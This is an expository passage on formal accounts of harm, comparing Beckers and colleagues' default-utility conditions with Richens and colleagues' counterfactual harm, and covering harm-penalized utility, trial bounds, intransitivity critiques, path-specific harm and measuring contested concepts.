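The phrase "had it not occurred" is also ambiguous when there are several alternatives. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. He harmed Batman if the alternatives include leaving him alone, but not if the only alternative is spraying both eyes.

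### Three conditions for harm

Beckers and his co-authors keep the comparison but replace the but-for test with the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition of actual cause, and add a *default utility* *d*, the level of wellbeing below which harm becomes possible. They bundle everything that matters to the person into one outcome variable, *O*, and scale utilities from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The event *X* = *x* *harms* her if, for some alternative *x*′, it meets two conditions:

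- **H1.** The actual outcome is worse than the default: *u*(*o*) < *d*.
- **H2.** *X* being *x* rather than *x*′ caused the outcome to be *o* rather than some better outcome *o*′.

It *strictly harms* her if it also meets a third:

- **H3.** The alternative would not in fact have left her even worse off: *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o*″), where *o*″ is what would have happened had *X* been *x*′ and nothing else been held fixed.

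H2 formalizes an earlier proposal by the philosopher Bontly. Causation in H2 is *contrastive*, meaning that we name both the alternative event and the alternative outcome. The outcomes *o*′ and *o*″ can differ because the better outcome *o*′ in H2 may appear only when we hold something fixed, as in AC2, while *o*″ in H3 is the outcome that would really have followed from the alternative event.

Whether an action counts as harm can depend on what *O* includes. In the invented hospital, the high dose damaged Mrs Adler's kidneys and she did not recover. If *O* includes only whether she recovers, the dose harmed her only if her infection was mild, because a stubborn one would have kept her ill on the standard dose too. If *O* also includes kidney damage, the dose harmed her in either case, and the probability of harm rises from 60% under the simple rule to 100%.

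### The heart attack and the cannonball

Let *H* be 1 if Batman has a heart attack, *C* be 1 if the cannonball hits him, and *D* be 1 if he dies. As with Suzy and Billy's rocks, these variables are too few, because they don't record what killed him. Beckers and his co-authors add *S* (he dies of the heart attack) and *K* (the cannonball kills him), with the equations:

- *S* = *H*
- *K* = *C* × (1 − *S*), so the cannonball kills him only if his heart is still beating
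- *D* = max(*S*, *K*)

| What we set | *S* | *K* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *H* = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *H* = 0, holding *K* at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Life has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the default is life. H1 holds because 0 is less than 1. H2 holds because, with *K* held at its actual value, Batman would have lived if he had not had the heart attack. H3 holds because, when *K* is not held fixed, he would have died even without the heart attack, and that outcome is no worse than what actually happened. The heart attack therefore strictly harmed him. The cannonball did not, because once his heart has stopped he dies whichever facts are held fixed.

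### The golf clubs and the tip

Let *X* be 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs and *O* be 1 if Robin has them, so that *O* = *X*. Batman keeps the clubs, so both are 0. H2 holds because keeping the clubs caused Robin to go without them. Whether Batman harmed Robin therefore depends on H1. Beckers and his co-authors set the default at having no clubs, since Robin isn't entitled to expect any. Robin's actual outcome equals the default, so H1 fails and Batman did not harm him.

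They compare this with a diner who decides not to tip his waiter. The same equation describes both cases, and we can use the same utilities, 1 for receiving the gift or tip and 0 for not receiving it.

| What happens | Default | Actual outcome below default? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batman gives his friend Robin no clubs | 0 | no | no |
| Batman gives no clubs to Robin, his caddy, who has received a set every season | 1 | yes | yes |
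| A diner in the United States leaves no tip | 1 | yes | yes |
| A diner leaves no tip in a European country where nobody expects one | 0 | no | no |

No analysis that uses only the equations and utilities can distinguish these cases, so a definition that does must include other information. Beckers and his co-authors include social expectations through the default.

*Quantifying Harm* allows the default to be a range rather than a single point, so an outcome can be neither a harm nor a benefit. If children at a birthday party usually receive presents worth $15 to $20, a present worth less harms the child who receives it, one worth more benefits her, and one within the range does neither.

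### The car that steered into a fence

An autonomous car on a motorway detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit in 8 seconds. The manufacturer's standard gives a driver 10 seconds to react to an alert, which is too long for the car to rely on Bob, its driver. The car steers into the safety fence instead, injuring him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. Bob says the car harmed him.

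In the manufacturer's model, *C* is 1 if there is a stationary car, and *F* is 1 if Bob's car steers for the fence and 0 if it does nothing. *FH* is 1 if Bob's car hits the fence, and *CH* is 1 if it hits the stationary car. The equations are *F* = *C*, *FH* = *F* and *CH* = *C* × (1 − *FH*). The outcome *O*, which is also Bob's utility, is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car.

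| What we set | *FH* | *CH* | *O* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *F* = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *F* = 0, holding *CH* at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the default is that Bob is unhurt, H1 holds. H2 holds because, as the last row shows, if the car had neither steered into the fence nor hit the other car, Bob would have been unhurt. But H3 fails because doing nothing would in fact have given him 0, so the car harmed Bob without strictly harming him. Beckers and his co-authors prove that in every such case the alternative would have strictly harmed the person, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

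Bob's model has a third option, *F* = 2, in which the car alerts him. He claims that he would then have swerved around the obstacle and back into his lane. If he is right, setting *F* to 2 would have made *O* = 1 without holding any other variable fixed, so all three conditions hold and the car strictly harmed him.

Beckers and his co-authors don't try to settle the dispute, but their analysis separates two questions in it. One is the factual question of whether Bob can react within 8 seconds, which investigators could test in a simulator. The other is what the manufacturer owed its customers. The manufacturer decided in advance that the car would never try an alert in such situations, and a model that leaves out that option treats the decision as if the manufacturer had no choice.

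Suppose Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. If the only alternative is no rescue, Veronica did not harm Betty under any default, because that alternative was worse. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, Veronica harmed Betty when the default is an unbroken arm, but not when the default is drowning.

Even in the manufacturer's own model, the finding that the car harmed Bob depends on a strange scenario in which his car stays on course towards a stationary car but somehow doesn't hit it. Some philosophers deny that cases with this structure involve any harm. H3 addresses their objection, but Beckers and his co-authors consider it quite rare for harm and strict harm to differ, and *Quantifying Harm* omits H3 for simplicity. In medicine, such cases may be common. Suppose an amputation saves a man from gangrene, and the model includes a variable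 for whether the gangrene spreads. Since it did not spread, we may hold that fixed, and then without the operation he keeps both his leg and his life. Under H1 and H2, the surgeon harmed him. Only H3 distinguishes this operation from a needless one, so a hospital that used the definition would want to keep H3.

### A default for the patient or for the doctor?

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) also uses a default, but its default is an action. An action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent taken the default action instead. Batman's default is to keep his golf clubs, so he doesn't harm Robin by keeping them. If Batman were a shop clerk and Robin had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm Robin.

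Under this definition, the default action never counts as harmful, because comparing it with itself shows no difference. Beckers and his co-authors give the counterexample of a doctor who prescribes a standard, reliable medicine to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than her illness. The medicine clearly harmed her, but the obvious default action is to follow clinical guidelines, which the doctor did. Using a default utility avoids this problem. Suppose the reaction has a utility of 0, the untreated illness 0.5 and a cure 1. The actual outcome is then below any sensible default, and the patient would have been better off without the medicine.

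Richens and his co-authors reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and does not have to be harmless. Anyone who asks about harm has to choose a default, just as a medical researcher who asks how well a treatment works has to choose what to compare it with. When we ask whether the medicine harmed the patient, we want to know what it did to her, so we should compare it with no treatment. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that the guidelines require, we should compare his inaction with that treatment, and we find that he harmed the patient. A passer-by with no duty of care who does nothing does not harm her, because doing nothing is his default.

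This answers the allergy case but makes the choice of comparison even more important. Beckers and colleagues object that nothing determines which actions may serve as defaults, and that the idea of a default has little purpose if any action can be one. A poor choice has strange results. They note that if "no treatment" is always the default, a hospital that treats none of its patients does not harm them.

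The deeper difference is that a default utility belongs to the person who may have been harmed, while a default action belongs to the person who may have caused the harm. Richens and his co-authors show why this matters with another story about golf clubs, retold here with Batman and Robin. Batman again keeps his clubs. He doesn't know that Eve plans to rob Robin. Eve wouldn't dare if Robin were holding a club, but he isn't, and she robs him. Eve surely harmed Robin, so the default utility has to be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Batman harmed Robin too, because Robin would have escaped the robbery if Batman had given him the clubs. With default actions, we can choose one for Eve (not robbing) and another for Batman (keeping his clubs), so only Eve counts as having harmed Robin.

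Beckers and his co-authors accept that Batman harmed Robin. They regard harm as morally neutral, so the verdict doesn't imply that Batman deserves any blame. They add that causing Robin to have no clubs is different from causing a robbery. This reply fits the previous section, which treated duty and foreknowledge as separate parts of blame. It would also let us apply the same concept of harm to forest fires, which have no duties. But their account isn't completely neutral, because it leaves out the agent's duties but still relies on the victim's entitlements. In the first golf club case, they chose Robin's default by asking what he was entitled to expect.

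### Which causal paths count?

Comparing an action with a default action is still a but-for test, so preemption remains a problem. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, Bob is no worse off than if Alice had left him alone. Richens et al. let the user choose which causal paths to count. If the user ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve's behaviour, the theft counts as harming Bob.

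Richens and his co-authors defend the freedom to choose which causal paths count with two stories that have the same equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Most people would probably say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, and fewer would say so in the second. Richens and his co-authors count only the direct path in the first story but every path in the second, because Alice shot Bob to prevent the torture. Under H1 to H3, both stories involve harm but not strict harm if the default is the best outcome. To get different verdicts, we have to lower the default in the second story to a quick death. Both methods therefore need a human judgment that the equations do not contain. Beckers and his co-authors object that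 choosing paths gives the modeller an extra degree of freedom to tailor the results.

Their own definition has the opposite weakness, because it lets us hold fixed any fact that helps to establish harm. In a counterexample from Richens and his co-authors, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved him, so under the definition the officer's decision harmed him, and even strictly harmed him.

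Beckers and his co-authors treat this as an unsolved problem about causation, and set it aside because it isn't specific to harm. Their diagnosis is fair, since the case of the bodyguard whose assassin reacts to him raises the same difficulty. But it doesn't help someone who has to apply the definition of harm, because every mistake in the definition of cause carries over into it.

### Can the default produce any verdict?

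Suppose Alice steals some money from Bob, and Eve replaces all of it. If Bob's default is what he had at the start, H1 fails, and the theft did not harm him. Richens and colleagues disagree, because they hold that stealing from someone harms him even if a third person pays him back. To count the theft as harm, we would have to set the default above what Bob ever owned. They object that there may be no way to choose a default beforehand, "beyond selecting whatever default utility gives the desired solution".

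Beckers and his co-authors answer that the objection about the theft confuses harm with wrongdoing. A modeller could also let *O* record Bob's money before Eve steps in, and then the theft would count as harming him. They answer the general complaint by saying that the flexibility is an advantage. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may agree on every fact and differ only about the default, and they can use the definition to state that difference exactly. Beckers and his co-authors give no rule for choosing a default, because they think many factors matter and reasonable people can disagree.

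The default gives less freedom than the objection suggests, because it appears only in H1. For example, Barney has a painful disease. Pills A and B together would cure him completely, A alone cures him partly, and nothing helps without A. Because he is misinformed, he takes A and skips B. He would have taken B only if he had skipped A. A partial cure is worse than a full one, so H1 holds if the default is full health. But taking A did not cause him to miss a better outcome, so H2 fails and pill A did not harm him, however high we set the default. Skipping B harmed him. A low enough default, by contrast, always removes the harm, so the freedom to choose one favours the accused. A company that may choose its own default can always clear itself, while its accusers still have to prove causation.

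There is a little evidence that people judge outcomes against a default that changes with context. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and others in which people made different choices about identical gambles depending on whether the context was low-value or high-value. They concede that the context might instead have changed how much people valued the money. They also call for empirical and philosophical studies of what determines the default. Until somebody does that work, a regulator who adopts the definition would have to write the defaults into the rules before any case arises.

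### Other ways to choose the comparison

Philosophers are still looking for a comparison that doesn't have to be chosen case by case. *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, by Thieme, keeps the counterfactual account but argues that it's a mistake to evaluate every act by the same criterion. On this account, a situation raises a question about what is good for the person, and only some acts are relevant alternatives for answering it. This is a natural way to describe the dispute over the fence, where Bob thinks an alert was a relevant alternative and the manufacturer doesn't.

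*What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a causal account with a historical baseline, under which an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off. If the baseline is how well off she was before the event, we can judge Robin's case without deciding what he was entitled to, because keeping the clubs from him leaves him as well off as he was. But an American waiter who gets no tip is also as well off as he was, so the two cases would again get the same verdict.

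Daniel Immerman's *Worse than Nothing Account* judges whether an action harms someone by comparing it with the agent's doing nothing. Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that it has fatal problems when an agent performs several actions at once. Such cases are awkward because doing nothing removes all the actions together. If a nurse gives a patient poison with one hand and water with the other, we can't tell from the comparison which one did the damage.

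Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise a further objection to the counterfactual account. They argue that an act that would harm someone should never leave her much better off than an alternative that would benefit her, and that the account breaks this rule. Suppose treatment A would leave a patient with a utility of 0.9, but if the doctor didn't give it, he would give a better one that would leave her at 1. Treatment B would leave her at 0.2, but if the doctor didn't give it, he would do nothing and she would be at 0.1. Under the account, A harms her and B benefits her, even though A would leave her much better off than B. Neil Feit replies that the argument relies on a questionable way of evaluating counterfactuals, but Carlson, Johansson and Risberg dispute this. The problem doesn't arise if both treatments are compared with the same default, whether that is a utility or an action, because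 harmful treatments then leave the patient below a fixed level and beneficial ones leave her above it.

In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh considers objections to an account limited in force when they show only that it gets certain special cases wrong. If he is right, getting such cases right also lends less support to H1 to H3, particularly where somebody chose the default after reading the story.

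## How can harm be measured when choosing between actions?

A yes-or-no definition of harm helps an investigator after an accident, but an agent choosing between actions needs a numerical measure of the harm from each. Beckers and colleagues call their definition only a first step, because in practice we often want the least harmful of several interventions. The measure must also be comparable with the expected benefit, since a drug that helps most patients may still hurt a few.

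Richens and colleagues supply such a number, based on their comparison with a default action. It counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. If an agent took action *a* and the outcome was *y*, the *counterfactual harm* is

harm = Σ P(*y*′ under *ā* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*))

Here *ā* is the default action, *x* is the person's circumstances before the action, and *U* is her utility. The sum runs over every outcome *y*′ that the default action might have produced. Swapping the two utilities gives the *counterfactual benefit*.

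In the invented hospital, let a recovery be worth 1 and any other outcome 0, and let the standard dose be the default. Mrs Adler did not recover on the high dose, but she had a 60% chance of recovering on the standard one. Recovery would have left her better off by 1, so the harm is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

To estimate harm before acting, we average this number over the outcomes that the action might have. Richens and his co-authors prove that the averages fit together neatly:

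expected utility of *a* − expected utility of *ā* = expected benefit − expected harm

Under the hospital's program, 720 of every 1,000 patients recover, compared with 700 if everyone gets the standard dose. The program cures 80 robust patients with stubborn infections who would have stayed ill on the standard dose, but 60 frail patients with mild infections who would have recovered on that dose don't recover, leaving a net gain of 20. The expected benefit is therefore 0.08 per patient, and the expected harm is 0.06.

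An agent that maximizes expected utility responds only to the difference of 0.02. It would be just as satisfied with a program that cured 20 extra patients and hurt nobody. Richens and his co-authors therefore replace the utility with a *harm-penalized utility*:

*V* = *U* − λ × harm

The number λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. With λ = 0 the agent is indifferent to harm, and with a positive λ it accepts one more unit of harm only for 1 + λ more units of benefit. The hospital's program scores 0.72 − 0.06λ. Giving everyone the standard dose scores 0.70, because the default does no harm compared with itself. The program is therefore better only if λ is below 1/3. A hospital that counts one harmed patient as heavily as one and a half helped patients has λ = 0.5, so it should switch the program off.

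### Same recovery rate, different deaths

Richens and his co-authors motivate the penalty with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. If the fatal reaction is equally common among patients who would have survived untreated and those who wouldn't, 100 patients divide up like this:

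| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recovers, and would have died untreated (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, so an agent that considers only recovery cannot choose between them. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1. An agent with any positive λ therefore prefers treatment 1, and Richens and his co-authors say that doctors systematically prefer it too.

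### Can an agent avoid harm without counterfactuals?

Designers have simpler ways to make an agent cautious, such as penalizing it for risk. An example in *Counterfactual harm* shows how this can go wrong. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her software assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and give back the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned.

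An assistant that maximizes the average return multiplies Alice's investment by 20, so she loses $2,000 if she would otherwise have lost $100. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the clever trade, which can only help her, and it cancels her investment if the penalty is large enough. The penalty includes market swings that would have happened anyway. A harm-averse assistant compares her return with what she would have earned without its help, so it never lowers her expected return.

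Another shortcut is to build the doctors' disapproval into the score by counting a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. This works as long as the treatments keep behaving the same way. Suppose the treatments swap mechanisms in a new population, so that treatment 1 is now the one that kills. Both recovery rates are still 80% and the outcome data look the same, so the agent keeps choosing treatment 1.

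Richens and his co-authors call an objective *factual* if it scores only the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They prove that, for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise would give a strictly harmful action the top score, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem requires a default and at least two other actions, none of which has a worst result as good as another's best. An agent that maximizes harm-penalized utility with a positive λ never selects a strictly harmful action, because the less harmful alternative would score higher.

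The theorem guarantees that a damaging change exists, but not that one is likely. The guarantee for harm-penalized utility also assumes that the agent knows the true causal model, even after the change. If the two treatments swapped mechanisms and a harm-averse agent kept its old equations, it too would choose treatment 1, and it could not detect the swap from the recovery rates.

For a more realistic test, Richens and his co-authors used a statistical model, fitted to data from randomized trials, that predicts how much a daily dose of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole reduces the severity of symptoms. They treated taking no drug as the default, so the drug harms a patient if her symptoms would have improved more without it. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg, and a harm aversion of 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Near 19.3 mg, a small increase in effect brings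 a large increase in harm. Giving up 0.2% of the effect halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%.

These percentages are relative, and the absolute harm was probably small. With λ = 100, the agent gives up 101 units of benefit to avoid one unit of harm, yet this setting changed the dose by only 2 mg. The result also depends on the fitted equation, which assumes that a patient's response parameters stay the same whatever dose she takes. No trial could test that assumption, because it links what happens to a patient on one dose with what would have happened to her on another.

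### Why a trial gives only bounds

Because nobody sees both outcomes in the same patient, a trial doesn't show how far the recoveries on two treatments overlap, and harm depends on the overlap. Researchers call the share of people whom an action leaves worse off the *fraction negatively affected*. In a trial at the invented hospital, 700 of every 1,000 patients would recover on the standard dose and 500 on the high dose. Each column of this table fits those results:

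| Patients who recover on | Fewest harmed | The hospital's equations | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doses | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Only the standard dose (harmed by the high dose) | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Only the high dose (helped by it) | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Neither dose | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The high dose harms at least 200 patients, because recoveries fall from 700 to 500. It harms at most 500, because only 500 fail to recover on it. The number harmed minus the number helped is 200 in every column, so the trial identifies the average effect exactly but only bounds the fraction negatively affected. In general, if a share *p* recovers under the default and a share *q* under the new treatment, that fraction lies between max(0, *p* − *q*) and min(*p*, 1 − *q*).

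For both treatments in the previous example, this range runs from 0 to 0.2. Trials of the two would give identical results, so a regulator would need other evidence, such as autopsies, to tell which one kills patients who would otherwise have lived.

Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose the hospital records who is frail. All robust patients recover on the high dose, so it harms none of them. None of the 500 frail patients recover on it, but 300 of them would recover on the standard dose, so it harms exactly 300. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) shows that calculating the bounds within groups of similar people and then averaging them never widens the range. The range rarely shrinks to a single number. It does here because frailty alone determines who recovers on the high dose.

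The same arithmetic limits what we can learn about an agent by watching it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that acts on an internal causal model and correctly predicts the average effects of its actions. Many models predict the same averages and therefore the same behaviour, so an observer can only put bounds on how much harm an action would do according to the agent's model. An agent that prescribes treatment 2 might have a model in which the treatment harms nobody, or one in which it harms a fifth of all patients.

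Fairness is even harder to infer from an agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues measure it by how differently a person would have fared, according to the agent's model, as a member of another group. They prove that the agent's behaviour doesn't narrow the range of this quantity beyond what the utility scale already allows. These results make it difficult to assign blame with formulas such as Chockler and Halpern's, which depend on what the agent believed. An investigator would have to look inside the agent or make assumptions about its model.

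### Three tuberculosis treatments

Counting the people harmed can also lead to inconsistent choices. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with an invented example about patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. The six outcomes in the example have utilities from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Average utility |
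|---|---|---|---|
| None | Death within a year (1), one-sixth of patients | Still latent (4), five-sixths | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), half | Cure with side effects (5), half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), five-sixths | Cure without side effects (6), one-sixth | 3.5 |

Doctors follow a simple rule in which they switch to a new treatment if it helps at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the treatment they use now. One trial compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. Every patient whom the antibiotics cure gains, since a cure is better than either death or latent infection. That makes at least half. The other half develop extensively resistant tuberculosis, which is worse than latent infection but better than death. If the sixth of patients who would have died are all in this half, they gain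 too, and the share rises to two-thirds. Similar reasoning gives the other rows:

| Switch | Share helped | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| No treatment to weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

Doctors who follow the rule switch to strong antibiotics after the first trial and to weak ones after the second. The weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. Such a ranking is *intransitive*: the second option beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third.

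Missing information is not to blame for this, because the cycle can occur even if we know how every patient would respond to every treatment. Here is one way to fill in the responses for six typical patients, which corrects a slip in one of the groups that Sawant and Stensrud list:

| Patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
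| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the two switches helps four patients and harms two, but going straight from no treatment to weak antibiotics helps two and harms four. Researchers often narrow the bounds by assuming that healthier patients tend to do better under every treatment. The patients' responses here satisfy that assumption, so it doesn't prevent the cycle.

### Average outcomes or individual losses?

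Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors should use *interventionist harm* instead. A treatment is harmful in this sense if its average utility is lower than that of the current standard of care. In the tuberculosis example, no switch is harmful, because all three averages are 3.5. Each treatment has a single average, so the ranking cannot be circular. A trial that identifies the average effects also identifies interventionist harm exactly, without assumptions about how one patient would have responded to two treatments.

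The ranking still depends on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud try a second scale that keeps the six outcomes in the same order but puts both cures far above any form of tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics then rank first with an average of 6, followed by weak antibiotics with 5 and no treatment with about 4.2. A third scale, which puts latent infection close to a cure, reverses this order. They point out that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments. Interventionist harm therefore gives consistent answers only after someone has decided how bad each outcome is.

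Defenders of counterfactual harm can reply that the cycle comes from a crude rule that counts the people harmed but ignores how much each of them loses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the share of people harmed the *harm rate* and the expected size of the loss the *harm value*. Sawant and Stensrud themselves say the cycle arises because the rule ignores the size of the losses. The standard of comparison also changes at every step, since the new treatment becomes the default for the next trial.

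The formula in *Counterfactual harm* includes the size of the loss and can use the same default for every comparison. If the default is no treatment, strong antibiotics leave two of the six patients 2 points worse off each, and weak ones leave four patients 1 point worse off each, so the expected harm is 4/6 for both. Giving no treatment has a harm of 0. A harm-averse doctor therefore ranks it first and the two antibiotics equal second, so the preferences don't form a cycle.

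*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives a more general defence based on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard consistency requirements (including transitivity) for choice under uncertainty. Preferences based on expected counterfactual utility satisfy these axioms if we describe each option by what would happen under every available action, not only by what does happen. The paper also derives a condition under which data identify expected counterfactual utility exactly, so some ways of counting harm allow exact identification, not just bounds.

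This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the choice still depends heavily on the default. A harm-averse doctor prefers strong antibiotics if they are the default, because their harm is then 0, and weak ones if those are the default. When the options have equal expected utility, any positive λ makes the default the preferred choice, so two hospitals with the same patients and values could recommend different treatments because their defaults differ.

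The most important disagreement is about the two treatments with 80% recovery. Interventionist harm rates them as equal if the only outcomes are recovery and death, even though, in every hundred patients, one treatment kills ten who would otherwise have lived. An interventionist can answer that nobody knows in advance which patients those are. A patient choosing for herself has an 80% chance of survival either way, and if survival is all she cares about, she has no reason to prefer treatment 1. Preferring it requires believing that a death the doctor causes is worse than a death the doctor fails to prevent. Sawant and Stensrud note that with only two outcomes and equal weights for helping and harming, both approaches always recommend the same treatment. Their recommendations can differ once harm gets extra weight.

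Giving harm extra weight makes more sense for an agent with a duty not to injure people than for a patient comparing her own chances. A hospital could reasonably choose treatments by their average outcomes and still report the bounds on the fraction of patients negatively affected, so that patients know how many people the treatment with the better average might hurt.

### Direct and indirect harm

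A treatment can help a patient in one way and hurt her in another. Yan and colleagues split the fraction negatively affected accordingly. They consider a drug that affects health both directly and through a *mediator*, a variable on the path from treatment to outcome, such as toxicity. They compare three situations for each patient:

1. She doesn't take the drug.
2. She takes the drug, but its toxicity stays at the level it would have had without the drug.
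3. She takes the drug and has whatever toxicity it causes.

*Direct harm* occurs if she is worse off in the second situation than in the first, and *indirect harm* if she is worse off in the third than in the second. *Total harm* compares the third with the first. In their example, half of the people belong to each of two groups, and 1 stands for good health:

| | No drug | Drug without added toxicity | Drug with its toxicity |
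|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Everyone ends up where they would have been without the drug, so total harm is 0. But the direct path harms everyone in group 1 and the indirect path harms everyone in group 2, so each path harms half of the population, and the two fractions add up to 1 instead of 0. The average direct and indirect effects do add up to the average total effect. The harm fractions don't, because each one counts only the people who lost something, so a gain on one path can't offset a loss on the other until we compare the end points.

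The parts are still useful. In the invented hospital, the high dose harms 300 of every 1,000 patients compared with the standard dose. If we split this harm with kidney damage as the mediator, direct harm is 0, because everyone would recover on the high dose if it didn't damage their kidneys. Indirect harm is 500, because kidney damage stops every frail patient from recovering. The extra 200 are frail patients with stubborn infections, who would not have recovered on the standard dose either. A drug that protects the kidneys would therefore save 500 patients on the high dose, but a manager who saw only the total would expect it to save 300.

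Yan and his co-authors also simulated a treatment whose direct and indirect effects were both positive on average. It still harmed 41% of people directly and 22.3% indirectly, and left 22% worse off in total. They also analysed Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered low-income families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and his co-authors estimate that the offer left between 34% and 48% of adults with worse mental health than they would otherwise have had. They estimate that between 32% and 46% were worse off for reasons other than neighbourhood poverty, and between 4% and 94% were worse off because of neighbourhood poverty, a range too wide to be of much use.

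These figures count even slight falls in the score, so they may be less alarming for a successful programme than they look. They also rely on stronger assumptions than the experiment did. Researchers assigned the vouchers at random, but families then chose where to live, and an unmeasured trait could have influenced both that choice and their later mental health.

### Adding up harm across people

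So far, harm to a population has been measured as an average or a count. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues argue that simply adding up each person's expected harm can lead to inappropriate answers, and they discuss alternatives from decision theory.

One reason to want an alternative to adding up expected harms is that the total can be the same for policies that many people would judge differently. Suppose death reduces a patient's utility by 1 unit and a headache reduces it by 0.001. One hospital policy kills one particular patient for certain, a second gives each of 1,000 patients a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, and a third gives 1,000 patients a headache. The total expected harm of each policy is 1. Many people would consider the headaches far less serious than the deaths, and some would object more strongly to the first policy than to the second because it sacrifices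 an identifiable patient.

Giving large losses extra weight would distinguish the headaches from the deaths, but not the first two policies from each other, since the loss in both is a death. A rule that distinguishes those two has to consider how each policy spreads the risk. A hospital that adopts either correction also has to decide how strong to make it, and patients who agree on every probability and utility may still disagree about that.

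## How is a contested concept turned into things that can be counted?

The formulas for harm take a patient's outcome and its utility as given, but somebody first has to decide which blood value amounts to kidney damage. Many harms have nothing like a blood value. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot demeans people has only the chatbot's text to go on, and people disagree about what is demeaning. Social scientists have the same difficulty with concepts such as democracy and media bias. Wallach and colleagues therefore borrow a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

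1. The *background concept* is everything that people might mean by the word.
2. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, with a list of things to look for and a rule for combining them.
3. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures and tools that produce the numbers, such as guidelines for annotators or a trained classifier.
4. The *measurements* are the numbers themselves.

### From "demeaning" to a number

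Four processes link these levels. *Systematization* narrows the background concept. In Wallach and colleagues' example, the company first decides which groups to consider, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then looks in sociolinguistics and social psychology for patterns to use as indicators, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease, and decides to add up the counts of these patterns.

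*Operationalization* turns the definition into a working procedure. If people will do the counting, the company has to choose them. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups have experience that outsiders lack, and crowdworkers cost the least but may need more training. The company also writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and runs pilot studies to find where annotators disagree.

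*Application* produces the measurements. Suppose the company samples the chatbot's outputs, and one reads, "Older workers are dead wood, and they spread through a company like a disease." The annotators count one comparison with an object and one with a disease, so the output scores 2.

*Interrogation* means checking whether that score of 2 can be trusted. Adding up the counts gives every pattern the same weight, so an output with a single reference to older workers as vermin scores only 1, although many people would find it worse than the output that scored 2. The company might then change the definition or the instruments and measure again.

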